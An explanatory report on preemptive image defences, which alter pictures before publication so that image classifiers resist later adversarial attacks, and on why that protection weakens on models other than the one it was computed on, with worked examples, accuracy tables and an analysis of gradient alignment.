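# Why preemptive image defences weaken on models they were not built on

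## What a preemptive defence does and how its loss on another model is measured

A preemptive image defence is a small change that an owner makes to a picture before publishing it, so that later attempts to fool or misuse the software that reads the picture fail. The owner computes this change on one model. Other models then process the published picture, such as the one behind a photo-sharing site, its later replacement, and perhaps one run by a service that copies the picture. The defence usually protects the picture less well on these models, and the size of the loss varies widely with the defence and the models involved.

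### Attacks, gradients and budgets

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the pixel values that makes the model misclassify the picture, though the picture looks the same to a person.

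To find such a change, an attacker uses the input gradient, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, how fast the model's error would rise if that number increased slightly. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any one number. With a budget of 8/255, a usual setting for CIFAR-10, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes this small can do a great deal of damage because there are so many of them. Suppose a toy model classifies pictures as cats or dogs. It rescales the 3,072 values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and answers "cat" if the products add up to more than zero. One cat picture gets a sum of 1.20. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers each value with a positive weight by 0.031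 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.0006, but all 3,072 together lower it by 1.93, to −0.73, so the model answers "dog".

In the toy model, the right direction for each value is the same for every picture because the weights never change. In a deep network it differs from picture to picture, so the attacker has to compute the gradient for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step along the gradient's signs could still change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks for testing defences.

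A preemptive defence makes the same kind of change in the opposite direction, before the picture is published. If the owner of the cat picture moves every value by 0.031 in the direction that raises the sum, the published picture scores 3.13. The attacker then lowers the score by 1.93 to 1.20, and the model still classifies the picture as "cat".

Now suppose the platform runs a different model. Its weights are the same size as those of the owner's model, but their signs match for only 60% of the values. This model also gives the original picture 1.20. The owner's change helps on 60% of the values and hurts on the other 40%, so it adds only about 0.39. The attacker works on the platform's own model and still takes off 1.93, which leaves −0.34, so the protection fails.

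Two real models may not agree even that far, but they often agree to some degree. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of these techniques, reports that a change computed on one model often deceives another model trained independently. Researchers call this transfer, and a defence for an unknown platform depends on it.

### The order of events

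Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, describe the situation a preemptive defence is for. A user uploads a photograph to a social network that tags pictures automatically. An interceptor alters the upload so that the network's software attaches a wrong tag, possibly an insulting one. Because the user has the picture before the interceptor does, the user alters it first, discards the original and uploads only the altered version. The interceptor then alters that version, and the platform's model tags the result.

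The owner and the interceptor each have a budget that limits how much they can change any value in the picture. In the simplest case, the interceptor doesn't know about the defence and measures the second change from the published picture, so the two changes can add up. Moon and colleagues gave both sides a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the picture the platform receives may differ from the photograph by as much as 16/255 at any value. For the defence to succeed, the model must classify the published picture correctly and give the same answer for every picture within the interceptor's reach.

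The platform applies both of the older families of defence. One hardens the model in training, usually by showing it attacked pictures with their correct labels, to produce what the field calls a robust model. This training takes a lot of computing and often leaves the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. The other family works when a picture arrives. The platform either tries to detect attacked pictures or cleans every picture before classifying it. Cleaning also alters pictures that nobody attacked. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) classes preemptive methods separately from training-time and post-attack defences, as a "pre-attack defense".

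*Fast Preemption* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), whose preemptive defence is called MSPD in the paper's current version, shows that cleaning can make a model less accurate on pictures that haven't been attacked. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures a model reads correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still reads correctly under attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. With DiffPure, a cleaning method that uses an image generator, robust accuracy rose to 87.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 89.2%. When the owner also protected the pictures beforehand, the figures were 93.3% and 94.4%. The preemptive change is therefore a useful addition to what a platform already does, and an owner can make it without the platform's cooperation.

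### Three models, one of them out of sight

A preemptive defence involves up to three models. The labelling classifier supplies the label that the owner pushes the picture towards, which saves labelling each picture by hand. It needs to be accurate, because if it labels a cat as a dog, the defence pushes the picture further towards "dog". It doesn't need to resist attacks, because it runs before any attacker sees the picture. The backbone, which many papers call the surrogate, supplies the gradients that the owner uses to compute the protective change. The target model is whatever model the platform runs on the published picture.

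One network can fill all three roles, as in Moon and colleagues' method, where the owner computes the protection on the platform's own classifier. A defence is matched when the backbone and target are the same model, as they are here, and mismatched otherwise. Wang and colleagues use three different networks because, they argue, real users are in that position.

Wang and colleagues also supply the popular example of the problem. In the introduction to the current version of their paper, they list protection "trained on Facebook but used on Instagram" among the limitations of earlier preemptive defences. The phrase follows an "e.g." and is an illustration, as they tested neither platform and ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger research collection of photographs. The example is also imperfect, since Facebook and Instagram both belong to Meta and might share models.

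The general point is sound, though. Zhang and colleagues observe that protectors can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures, and therefore reverse the usual grading of difficulty. Research on attacks treats an attacker with full access to the model as the informative worst case, but for a protector the hard and realistic case is having no access. Moon and Wang and their colleagues include attackers with full access to the target in their evaluations, so in a mismatched test the attacker may know the target perfectly while the protector has never seen it.

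Owners must settle on the protective change when they publish a picture and cannot recompute it afterwards, while the operator can replace the model at any time. *VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting pictures from AI editing, notes that a protected image may later meet an editing model that has changed. People who try to make their pictures useless as training material also generally know neither the architecture of the unauthorised model nor the data it was pretrained on, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026). In that paper's tests with different pretraining data, two older protections broke down, and models trained on the protected pictures reached accuracies of 56.51% and 42.76%.

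### Gain, share saved and the fixed-target gap

Three measures are useful for stating how much protection survives on a given target.

The gain is the target's robust accuracy on protected pictures minus its robust accuracy on unprotected ones, under the same attack. It is the plainest of the measures, but it takes no account of how much there was to rescue. The share saved does. It divides the gain by the damage that the attack does to the undefended target:

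share saved = gain ÷ (undefended clean accuracy − undefended robust accuracy)

Wang and colleagues' figures for one robust target, a large network called WideResNet-94-16, show how differently the two can behave. They kept the defender's budget at 8/255 and varied the attacker's. Without protection or attack, the model classified 93.9% of the pictures correctly. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers.

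| Attacker's budget | Robust accuracy, undefended | Robust accuracy, protected | Gain (points) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 92.8% | 4.9 | 82% |
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 88.1% | 11.0 | 65% |
| 16/255 | 38.0% | 60.3% | 22.3 | 40% |

The margin grows, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their defence holds up against strong attacks. But the damage grows faster, so the share that the defence repairs falls by half from the top row to the bottom. Both readings are correct, so both numbers are useful. The share saved becomes unstable when an attack does little damage, because the divisor is small. It can also pass 100%, since a good defence sometimes makes the model read pictures better than it read the originals.

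Raw robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well a defence carries over when the targets differ. Under the same kind of attack at 8/255, the same defence raised WideResNet-94-16 from 77.1% to 88.1% and a second robust model from 60.2% to 78.7%. WideResNet-94-16 had the higher final score, but the second model gained more, at 18.5 points against 11. The second model's share saved was somewhat lower, at 57% against 65%. The raw scores mostly reflect how robust the two targets were to begin with, since WideResNet-94-16 without the defence did almost as well as the second model with it.

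Comparing robust accuracy across models can even make a loss look like an improvement. Suppose protection computed on model A raises robust accuracy from 50% to 80% on A, and the same protected images raise it from 75% to 85% on model B. The final score is higher on B, but the gain is only 10 points, compared with 30 on A. The difference in gain doesn't measure the loss from the mismatch either, because B had less room to improve and might have gained little from any protection.

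Measuring the loss requires a second figure for B. The fixed-target gap is the target's robust accuracy on images protected with the target as backbone, minus its robust accuracy on images protected with another backbone. The images, the attack, both budgets and the algorithm stay the same. If B reaches 85% with protection computed on another model and would have reached 90% with protection computed on B, the gap is 5 points, which is the accuracy lost by not knowing the target. A researcher who has both models can compute the gap, but an owner in the real world cannot. Wang and colleagues report that direct access to the target improves their defence further, but they call such access impractical in real-world use.

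A small gap is good news only if the matched protection works. Wang and colleagues also tried to protect images for ResNet-56, a classifier that had not been trained against attacks. Its robust accuracy was 2.5% without protection, 4.0% with protection from a robust backbone and 4.3% with protection computed on ResNet-56 itself. The gap is only 0.3 points, but even the matched protection recovered only about 2% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The weakness here is in the target model, so a better backbone could hardly have helped.

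### Pictures that stay readable and pictures that become unusable

All of this assumes that the owner wants the platform to read the picture correctly, but many owners want the opposite. Moon and colleagues contrast their aim with that of the face-privacy tools Fawkes and LowKey, which alter portraits before upload so that recognition systems fail to identify the person. Other tools try to spoil the output of image editors. *PREEMPT* (2026), a benchmark for such protections, tests four of them, including PhotoGuard and Mist, at a budget of 12/255 on artworks, faces and photographs of objects. It edits the images with two openly available models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and InstructPix2Pix.

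The opponent differs between the two cases. When the protection is meant to keep the picture readable, the platform is on the owner's side and a third party attacks, so the protection has to withstand every alteration within the attacker's budget. When the protection is meant to make the picture unusable, the opponent is whoever operates the model. The protection has to make that model fail whatever the operator does to the picture first, from routine compression to deliberate attempts to remove the protective change. An operator who notices the protection can also adapt to it, which a friendly platform has no reason to do.

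Both kinds of protection depend on an unseen model. A portrait owner who computes a cloak on an open face-recognition model needs it to work on the commercial service that will index the photograph, just as Moon's social-media user needs the tagging software to resist attacks. The share saved does not suit protections meant to make a model fail, because it counts correct readings as successes. The gain and the fixed-target gap still work if failed identifications or spoiled edits are counted instead of correct answers.

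## Protection computed on the platform's own classifier

Moon and colleagues compute and test the protective change on the platform's own classifier in every experiment they report. There, the defence recovers most of the accuracy lost to an attack. When Wang and colleagues tested the protected pictures on other networks, the defence recovered about half of the lost accuracy or less.

### The robust region of one classifier

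Moon and colleagues define a classifier's robust region as the set of pictures whose label stays the same whatever an attacker does to them within a given budget. Many ordinary photographs lie outside it. For example, the classifier may label a photograph of a cat correctly but label another picture within 8/255 of it as a dog. The owner looks for a correctly labelled picture inside the region that differs from the photograph by no more than the owner's own budget.

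The region is specific to one classifier. Another network divides pictures into classes along different boundaries, so a picture deep inside one network's region may sit at the edge of another's. Moon and colleagues' definition covers only one classifier, so an owner cannot use it to specify a picture that is safe on a platform whose model is unknown.

The label also comes from that classifier, so if it misclassifies the original image, the owner protects the wrong label. Protection therefore cannot raise accuracy above the classifier's clean accuracy, which was 86.72% in the CIFAR-10 test with and without the protective change.

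### Attack the picture, then move it against the attack

Moon and colleagues write the owner's problem as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which is why later papers call the method "bi-level":

minimise over p, maximise over a: L(a, c(x)), with |p − x| ≤ δ and |a − p| ≤ ε for every pixel value

x is the original photograph, p is the published picture, a is the picture after the interceptor has altered it, and c(x) is the class that the classifier gives to the original. δ is the owner's budget and ε is the interceptor's. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to c(x), so it is large when that probability is low. The inner maximisation finds the interceptor's best attack on p. The outer minimisation finds the p that the owner should publish, for which the best attack produces the lowest loss.

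They derived this formula from a simpler one that counted two failures: the classifier reads the published picture differently from the original, or some attack changes its answer. Counts have no useful gradient, so they replaced them with the loss. They then dropped the term for the unattacked picture, since an interceptor can leave the picture unchanged and the worst attack is therefore at least as bad as no attack. A short proof shows that if the worst-case loss is below about 0.693, the classifier still gives the right class a probability of at least one half under attack, so the remaining term guards against both failures. The loss fell below that threshold for 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that the classifier read correctly.

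The algorithm then goes as follows, with the settings for a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

1. Begin with the original photograph, or with a random picture within 8/255 of it.
2. Attack the current picture. Shift every value at random within 8/255, then take 20 steps of 2/255 along the signs of the gradient to raise the loss, never straying more than 8/255 from the current picture.
3. Work out how the loss on the attacked picture would respond to changes in the current picture, and move the current picture in the direction that lowers it.
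4. Keep every value within 8/255 of the original and go back to step 2, for 100 rounds in all.

If a pixel has a value of 120 and the attack in the first round lowers it, the owner's update raises it a little. If the attacks in later rounds also lower it, the updates can raise it as far as 128, and an interceptor who subtracts 8 only returns it to 120. But a deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes, and by the fiftieth round the worst attack may involve raising that value. The method therefore computes a new attack in every round, whereas the toy model in the previous section needed only one push.

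Step 3 has to differentiate through the 20 gradient steps that turn the current picture into the attacked one. Differentiating a gradient step normally requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. With a per-pixel budget those terms vanish, because each step uses only the signs of the gradient and a small shift in the picture leaves the signs unchanged. Moon and colleagues also used a budget on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares (the ℓ2 norm). The second derivatives do not vanish there, but in their test including them made the updates unstable and the protection failed, so the team left them out.

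Even so, each round needs 21 gradient computations, so a picture takes about 2,100, all on the same network. Wang and colleagues timed the method at 34 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 38 seconds for an ImageNet one on a data-centre graphics processor.

### Fitting the classifier to the protection

Moon and colleagues also train a classifier specifically for pictures that owners will protect. Ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures, pushes the boundaries between classes away from the originals. Their version first moves each picture in the direction that makes the network more confident of the true label, then attacks the moved picture and trains the network on the result. The first move approximates the protection with a single gradient step, because running the full 100 rounds on every training picture would be far too slow.

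The network then only has to resist attacks around the protected images, so the originals can lie close to a decision boundary. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.72% to 88.54%.

Training the classifier together with the protection also ties the protection more closely to one model. During training, the network's own gradient determines where each picture moves, and the network learns to be robust at those places. Each update to the network changes the gradient and therefore the places, and the network and the places gradually come to match over the 200 passes through the data. There is no reason to expect a model that another platform trained in the usual way to be robust there. The scheme also requires the platform to retrain its classifier, whereas an owner can apply the protective change alone. Unprotected pictures may fare worse on the fitted classifier, since it wasn't trained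 to be robust around them. Moon and colleagues don't report its robust accuracy on such pictures.

### The matched results

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a Wide ResNet-34-10, a mid-sized convolutional network already hardened with ordinary adversarial training, and gave the attack and the protection a budget of 8/255 each. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy on all 10,000 test pictures rose from 51.68% without protection to 81.70% with it. The attack had lowered accuracy by 35 points, and the protection restored 30 of them, or 86%. With the fitted classifier, robust accuracy was 82.88%, so retraining added a little over one point and most of the benefit came from changing the pictures.

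Accuracy depended somewhat on the interceptor's choice of attack. The ordinary robust classifier kept 86.23% accuracy, almost its full clean accuracy, against 20-step PGD, the attack that the algorithm simulates in every round. AutoAttack, which the owner had not simulated, lowered accuracy by another four and a half points.

On ImageNet, the classifier was weaker to begin with and both budgets were 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 27.52% to 47.14%, or to 48.24% with the fitted classifier. The share saved with the ordinary robust classifier was 68%, so the method did noticeably worse than on the small images, even with the right backbone.

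These scores are for what Moon and colleagues call a grey-box interceptor, who fully knows the platform's classifier but does not know that the owner has altered the picture. They also tested a white-box interceptor, who knows the defence and its settings, runs the algorithm backwards to estimate the discarded original, and attacks that estimate. With the per-pixel budget, accuracy under this attack stayed at the clean level.

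That perfect score depends heavily on how the attack was judged. Moon and colleagues counted a white-box attack only if the altered picture lay within the budget of the true original, which the interceptor never sees, and one stray pixel is enough to break a per-pixel limit. Under the ℓ2 budget, which a stray pixel is less likely to break, the white-box interceptor cut the fitted CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 80.79%, compared with 89.32% for the grey-box one. Wang and colleagues later measured the attack from the published picture instead and used a simpler method, applying the same defence a second time and subtracting the change it makes. Against a shortened two-round version of the bi-level method, an attacker who knew the backbone reduced robust accuracy on a large unseen network from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the 74.0% measured without any protection.

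### The same method on unseen networks

Moon and colleagues did not test their protected pictures on a second classifier. Wang and colleagues ran such a test as part of the case for their own defence. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they computed bi-level protection on the method's own backbone, then tested the pictures on that backbone and on two robust models not used to compute the protection. One, RaWideResNet-70-16, is a large convolutional network. The other, XCiT-L12, is a transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Wang and colleagues' numbers and do not appear in their paper.

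| Target model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, undefended | Robust accuracy, protected | Gain (points) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backbone itself (matched) | 89.1% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 39.4 | 84% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.5% | 71.4% | 82.7% | 11.3 | 51% |
| XCiT-L12 | 92.8% | 57.9% | 70.8% | 12.9 | 37% |

RaWideResNet-70-16 started far ahead of the backbone but finished only slightly ahead, because the backbone had much more to recover and recovered most of it. The matched share of 84% is close to the 86% in Moon and colleagues' own test, which suggests that Wang and colleagues ran the method properly.

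The shares are rough. They combine an experiment on backbones and targets with a separate list of undefended scores, so a small difference between the two runs would directly change the shares. One point of robust accuracy changes the share by nearly five points on RaWideResNet-70-16 and about three on XCiT-L12. The 84% also assumes that 89.1% is the right ceiling for the backbone. A ceiling five points lower would give 94% and one five points higher 76%, both still far above the other two rows.

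A more serious limit is that these figures include no run with XCiT-L12 or RaWideResNet-70-16 as the backbone, so they give no fixed-target gap. They support the claim that the method recovers a much smaller part of the damage on these two networks than on its own backbone, but they don't measure how much of the difference the mismatch caused.

The source of the labels made little difference to the scores on the two unseen networks. A separate, more accurate classifier supplied the labels for the table. When the bi-level network supplied its own, as in the original method, the scores were 81.3% and 71.3%, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher than in the table.

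In the current version of their paper, Wang and colleagues test the original method on ten unseen CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack. Average robust accuracy rose from 61.0% to 73.1%, a share saved of 41%. The share ranged from 30% to 47% on individual networks and was 43% on RaWideResNet-70-16, somewhat below the 51% in the table. An owner who protects pictures on a robust network other than the platform's can expect to benefit, but only about half as much as when the networks match.

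On ImageNet the drop looks steeper. The same method raised the accuracy of Swin-L, a large robust transformer, from 67.0% to 71.6%. That undid only 18% of the damage, compared with the 68% Moon and colleagues restored on their own classifier. The comparison is only approximate because Swin-L is much stronger than that classifier, but it does not support the idea that the protection transfers well to other models.

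Liang and Pun, whose own defence needs no backbone, describe the existing methods as "tightly coupled with well-trained surrogate classifiers". That is fair, though some of the protection does carry over to other models. Moon and colleagues found that enlarging both budgets gave the protected pictures more vivid colours and crisper outlines. The changes brought out features a person would use, such as the snow on a mountain peak or the colour of a fox's fur, and other networks may well use these features too.

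### Unadversarial examples: objects that are easy to recognise

Moon and colleagues name *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) as the closest earlier work on helping a classifier by changing the objects it classifies. That paper assumes a designer who controls both the model and some of those objects, such as a drone operator who can repaint the landing pad. The goal is reliable recognition in fog or snow, from odd angles and through poor cameras, with no attacker involved.

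To make a patch for the class "racing car", a program pastes a random square onto training pictures of racing cars at random positions and angles. It then computes the gradient of a trained classifier's loss with respect to the square and changes the square to lower the loss. This is the outer half of the bi-level method without the attack inside it. A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet picture raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average across 15 kinds of corruption, none of which were used in making the patch. When such a patch was printed on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped to a toy racing car, the share of camera positions from which a classifier recognised the toy rose from 22% to 83%.

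Salman and colleagues describe optimising the surface textures of three-dimensional objects on ResNet-50 and testing them in a simulator with the smaller ResNet-18. The textures improved recognition despite the mismatch. However, the two networks belong to the same family and learned from the same data, and Salman and colleagues don't present this as a test of transfer.

Wang and colleagues repurposed the technique as a protective change spread over the whole picture and limited to 8/255. On ten unseen robust networks it raised average robust accuracy from 61.0% to 62.3%. On the largest, WideResNet-94-16, stopping after two rounds of optimisation gave 77.1%, but the full 100 rounds left robust accuracy at its original 74.0% because the extra optimisation had fitted the pictures more closely to the backbone.

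### A5: a guarantee for one classifier

Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, designed their defence, A5, for the interceptor problem. They wanted a guarantee, where Moon and colleagues had only test results. Moon and colleagues' algorithm looks for strong attacks and defends against those it finds. A5 follows the whole range of possible altered pictures through the network, layer by layer, to calculate the lowest score the correct class could get and the highest score each other class could get. If the correct class still scores highest in that worst case, no attack within the budget can succeed. The calculation is often pessimistic, so a picture may be safe even when A5 can't certify it.

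In the version closest to practical use, a small second network, the robustifier, learns to produce protective changes in one pass, without a label or repeated optimisation. Frosio and Kautz imagine it inside a camera or phone that sends pictures to a known classifier. They train the robustifier for that specific classifier, and the certificate holds only for that classifier because it is calculated using the classifier's weights. The changes may still offer some protection on another model, but without a guarantee.

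With both budgets at 8/255, the gains on CIFAR-10 were modest. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 33.7% to 38.6%, and certified accuracy rose from 32.9% to 38.1%. Training the classifier and the robustifier together brought accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.4%. These figures are low partly because making a classifier certifiable reduces its accuracy, and the starting classifier labelled only 45.4% of unattacked images correctly. The defence also needs a classifier that already has some robustness. On handwritten digits, it could certify nothing for a network without robust training.

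Frosio and Kautz also applied the same calculation to physical objects. They redesigned the shapes of 62 printed characters so that an interceptor would find it harder to make text-recognition software misread a scan. When they trained the classifier alongside the new shapes, the worst-case error was 4.2%, compared with 13.9% for a conventional certified defence.

They wrote that they did not know whether their protection generalises to other classifiers as attacks do. In one discouraging test by Wang and colleagues, the unseen WideResNet-94-16 had a robust accuracy of 73.7% on pictures protected with A5 at 8/255, against 74.0% on unprotected pictures, and its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3%.

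Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small budget and to A5's origins as a defence for physical objects, but the change of model is a more likely cause. Frosio and Kautz ran most of their experiments on digital pictures, and with the same budget of 8/255 they gained five points on the classifier that the robustifier was trained for. However, WideResNet-94-16 is also a far stronger network than the one behind A5, and a robustifier trained with a classifier of 45% accuracy may be of little help to any strong model. Testing A5 on a second certified classifier of similar strength would help distinguish these explanations.

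## Why protection carries over to some models and not to others

Moon and colleagues' protection partly carried over to other networks, but A5's did not in its only test. How much protection carries over depends largely on how similarly the backbone and the target model respond to small changes in the same image. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the angle between the two models' input gradients.

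### The angle between two gradients

A model's input gradient for a picture points in the direction in which a very small step of a given length raises the model's loss the most. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients for the same picture. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

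*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) uses the same cosine between gradients to check whether a change that fools one model is likely to fool another. The paper combines simple classifiers into one robust model, so it aims for gradients that disagree, so that a single change does not fool all the classifiers. An owner who protects a picture for an unknown platform wants a backbone whose gradient agrees with the target's.

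The effect of the owner's change on the target follows from a short calculation. For a small change δ, the target's loss changes by roughly

g_t · δ

where g_t is the target's gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists value by value and adding up the products. The owner takes a step of length s against the backbone's gradient g_b, so δ = −s × g_b / |g_b|, where |g_b| is the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Putting this into the first expression gives

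change in the target's loss ≈ −s × |g_t| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the backbone's gradient cancels out. What remains is the length of the step, the target's own sensitivity and the cosine.

Suppose a target's gradient has a length of 0.3 and its loss on a picture is 0.60, so it gives the right class a probability of 55%. In each of the following cases, the owner uses the whole budget by changing every value by 8/255, and this change has a length of about 1.74. With the target itself as the backbone, the cosine is 1 and the loss falls by 0.52 to 0.08, which raises the probability to 92%. With a cosine of 0.49, the loss falls by 0.26 and the probability rises to 71%. With a cosine of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.005 and the probability stays at 55%.

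The same rule holds for the cat-and-dog model from the start of the report. The platform's weights had the same signs as the owner's for 60% of the values, so the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The owner's change added 0.39 to the platform's score, about a fifth of the 1.93 it added on the owner's model.

The rule is approximate partly because, under a per-pixel budget, the owner usually changes each value by the same amount and takes only the sign from the gradient, so the step doesn't point exactly along the gradient. If the gradients' values follow a bell curve, this reduces the effect by about 20% at any cosine, so the effect still grows in proportion to the cosine.

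Curvature matters more, because the target's gradient changes as the picture changes, and a long step can run past the region where the calculation holds. Wang and colleagues use a standard bound that adds a penalty of (β/2) × s² to the loss, where β limits how fast the gradient can change. Under this bound, the target's loss is certain to fall only if the step is shorter than 2 × |g_t| × cos θ / β. When the cosine drops from 0.49 to 0.01, this limit becomes 49 times shorter, so an owner who still takes the full step on a poorly aligned backbone has no assurance that it helps the target.

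### Lemma 1 and the angle that enters twice

Wang and colleagues base their case for transfer on their Lemma 1. Under this lemma, protection computed on the backbone also works on the target if the two models' gradients share a "vulnerable subspace", meaning directions to which both models are sensitive.

1. Assume that the cosine is positive. Project the backbone's gradient onto the target's, and call the line through the result the shared subspace.
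2. Take an attack on the backbone and split it into a part along this line and a part at right angles to it.
3. Reverse the part along the line and add it to the picture as the defence.
4. Multiply this defence by the target's gradient to find how far the target's loss falls.

In step 4, Wang and colleagues get an answer containing the square of the cosine, and they conclude that the defence's effectiveness "scales quadratically" with the cosine. The direct calculation above correctly gives the cosine itself. One cosine belongs in the proof, because the part of the attack along the line is shorter than the whole attack by that factor. Wang and colleagues add a second when they multiply the two lists, but that part of the attack points straight along the target's gradient, as they note, so no further angle is involved. Without the second cosine, their formula agrees with the direct one.

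They also note that in practice they reverse the whole attack, not just the part along the line. To first order this makes no difference, because the part at right angles to the line doesn't change the target's loss.

The two versions are easy to test on the cat-and-dog model because its score is an exact sum. At a cosine of 0.2, the squared rule predicts that the owner's change adds 4% of 1.93, or 0.08, but it actually adds 0.39.

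Correcting the rule from squared to linear raises the predicted protection for owners whose backbone is only partly aligned. A backbone at a cosine of 0.21 would deliver 21% of the matched effect instead of about 4%, and one at 0.49 would deliver 49% instead of about 24%. The lemma's main conclusion, that better alignment gives more protection, still holds.

Two other steps are weaker than they look. Wang and colleagues list a larger shared subspace as a benefit of closer alignment, but alignment cannot enlarge the subspace, because under their definition it is always a single line, the direction of the target's gradient. They also assume that robust models have a positive cosine on average, which a full proof would have to derive. Even if the average is positive, the cosine can be negative for individual pictures, and on those the owner's change raises the target's loss.

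The lemma is also limited because it describes the target's loss on the protected picture before anyone attacks it, while the owner cares about what happens after an attack. Wang and colleagues concede that a lower loss doesn't guarantee robustness, though they expect pictures with a low loss to be harder to attack. That expectation is reasonable, but it needs testing.

### Five backbones and one transformer

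The test used five backbones, two ordinary and three robust, to compute protection for the same target, XCiT-L12, the robust transformer from the earlier comparison. The images came from CIFAR-10. Without protection, XCiT-L12 correctly classified 92.8% of unattacked images.

| Backbone | Training | Parameters | Mean cosine with XCiT-L12 | Clean accuracy of XCiT-L12 on protected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
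| ResNet-56 | ordinary | 0.9 million | 0.005 | 92.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 36.5 million | 0.012 | 92.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | robust | 36.5 million | 0.21 | 95.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | robust | 356 million | 0.48 | 95.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | robust | 11.2 million | 0.49 | 95.3% |

The first two cosines are practically zero. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in size, so an ordinary backbone's gradient gives roughly as much information about this target as a random direction would. A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, which is far closer agreement than chance would produce.

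Protection followed the same pattern. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, XCiT-L12 had a robust accuracy of 60.2% without protection. Protection from the ordinary ResNet-56 raised this to 61.0%, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to 61.2%, and PreActResNet-18 to 78.7%. The ordinary backbones recovered 2% to 3% of the damage, and PreActResNet-18 recovered 57%.

The two WideResNet-28-10 networks give the most informative comparison because they differ only in training. Robust training raised the cosine with the target from 0.012 to 0.21, and clean accuracy on protected pictures from 92.6% to 95.0%. Size mattered much less. WideResNet-94-16 has about 32 times as many parameters as PreActResNet-18 and took more than ten times as long per picture, yet its cosine was no higher.

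The results fit neither version of the rule closely. Going from a cosine of 0.21 to 0.49 added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, perhaps because the labelling classifier's own mistakes limit how high clean accuracy can go. At the low end of the cosine range, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gained one point of robust accuracy. If gains scaled from the 18.5 points of PreActResNet-18, the linear rule would predict about half a point and the squared rule about a hundredth of a point. This check is rough because accuracy is not the same as loss, but it gives no support to the squared rule.

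Wang and colleagues also measured the target's loss directly and report that it falls as the cosine rises. The losses are weaker evidence than the accuracies because they are averaged over only 100 images. A single image that the model gets wrong with high confidence, at a loss of 4, would raise the overall average by 0.04. Without protection that average was 0.39, with 0.30 for successful cases and 0.52 for failures, which implies that the failure figure comes from about 40 images.

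A larger limitation is that all five measurements involve a single target. The robust backbones also differ from the ordinary ones in more than their cosines. The changes they produce may help because they strengthen visible features of the object, in which case the cosine would correlate with a backbone's success without causing it. Testing this would require comparing many robust backbones with different cosines on several targets.

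### Why robust models agree with one another

A classifier in ordinary training will use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that no person would notice. There are very many of these textures, and which ones a network picks up depends on its architecture and on chance in training, so two equally accurate networks can react to quite different pixels. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change to the image. Adversarial training therefore penalises a network for relying on such patterns and pushes it towards features that a small change cannot erase, such as the outline of a car. Every network that learns to use outlines will be sensitive to changes in roughly the same parts of the picture.

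Wang and colleagues show the changes that different backbones produce for a picture of a car. The changes from robust models have a recognisable car shape, while those from ordinary models look like noise.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares the internal representations of networks trained in different ways. On attacked images, the representations of ordinary networks differed considerably, especially in the later layers, and adversarial training made them much more alike. The paper relates this to a 2022 finding by Jones and colleagues that robust networks converge on similar representations whatever their architecture.

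*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that networks process pictures more similarly as they become more robust, but their predictions on ordinary pictures agree less. The paper attributes this to the final classification layers, which probably hadn't converged. This matters for protection because an input gradient is computed from the output back through that final layer. Two robust networks can therefore use the same features but weight them differently, which may partly explain why a robust backbone can have a cosine of only 0.21 with a robust target.

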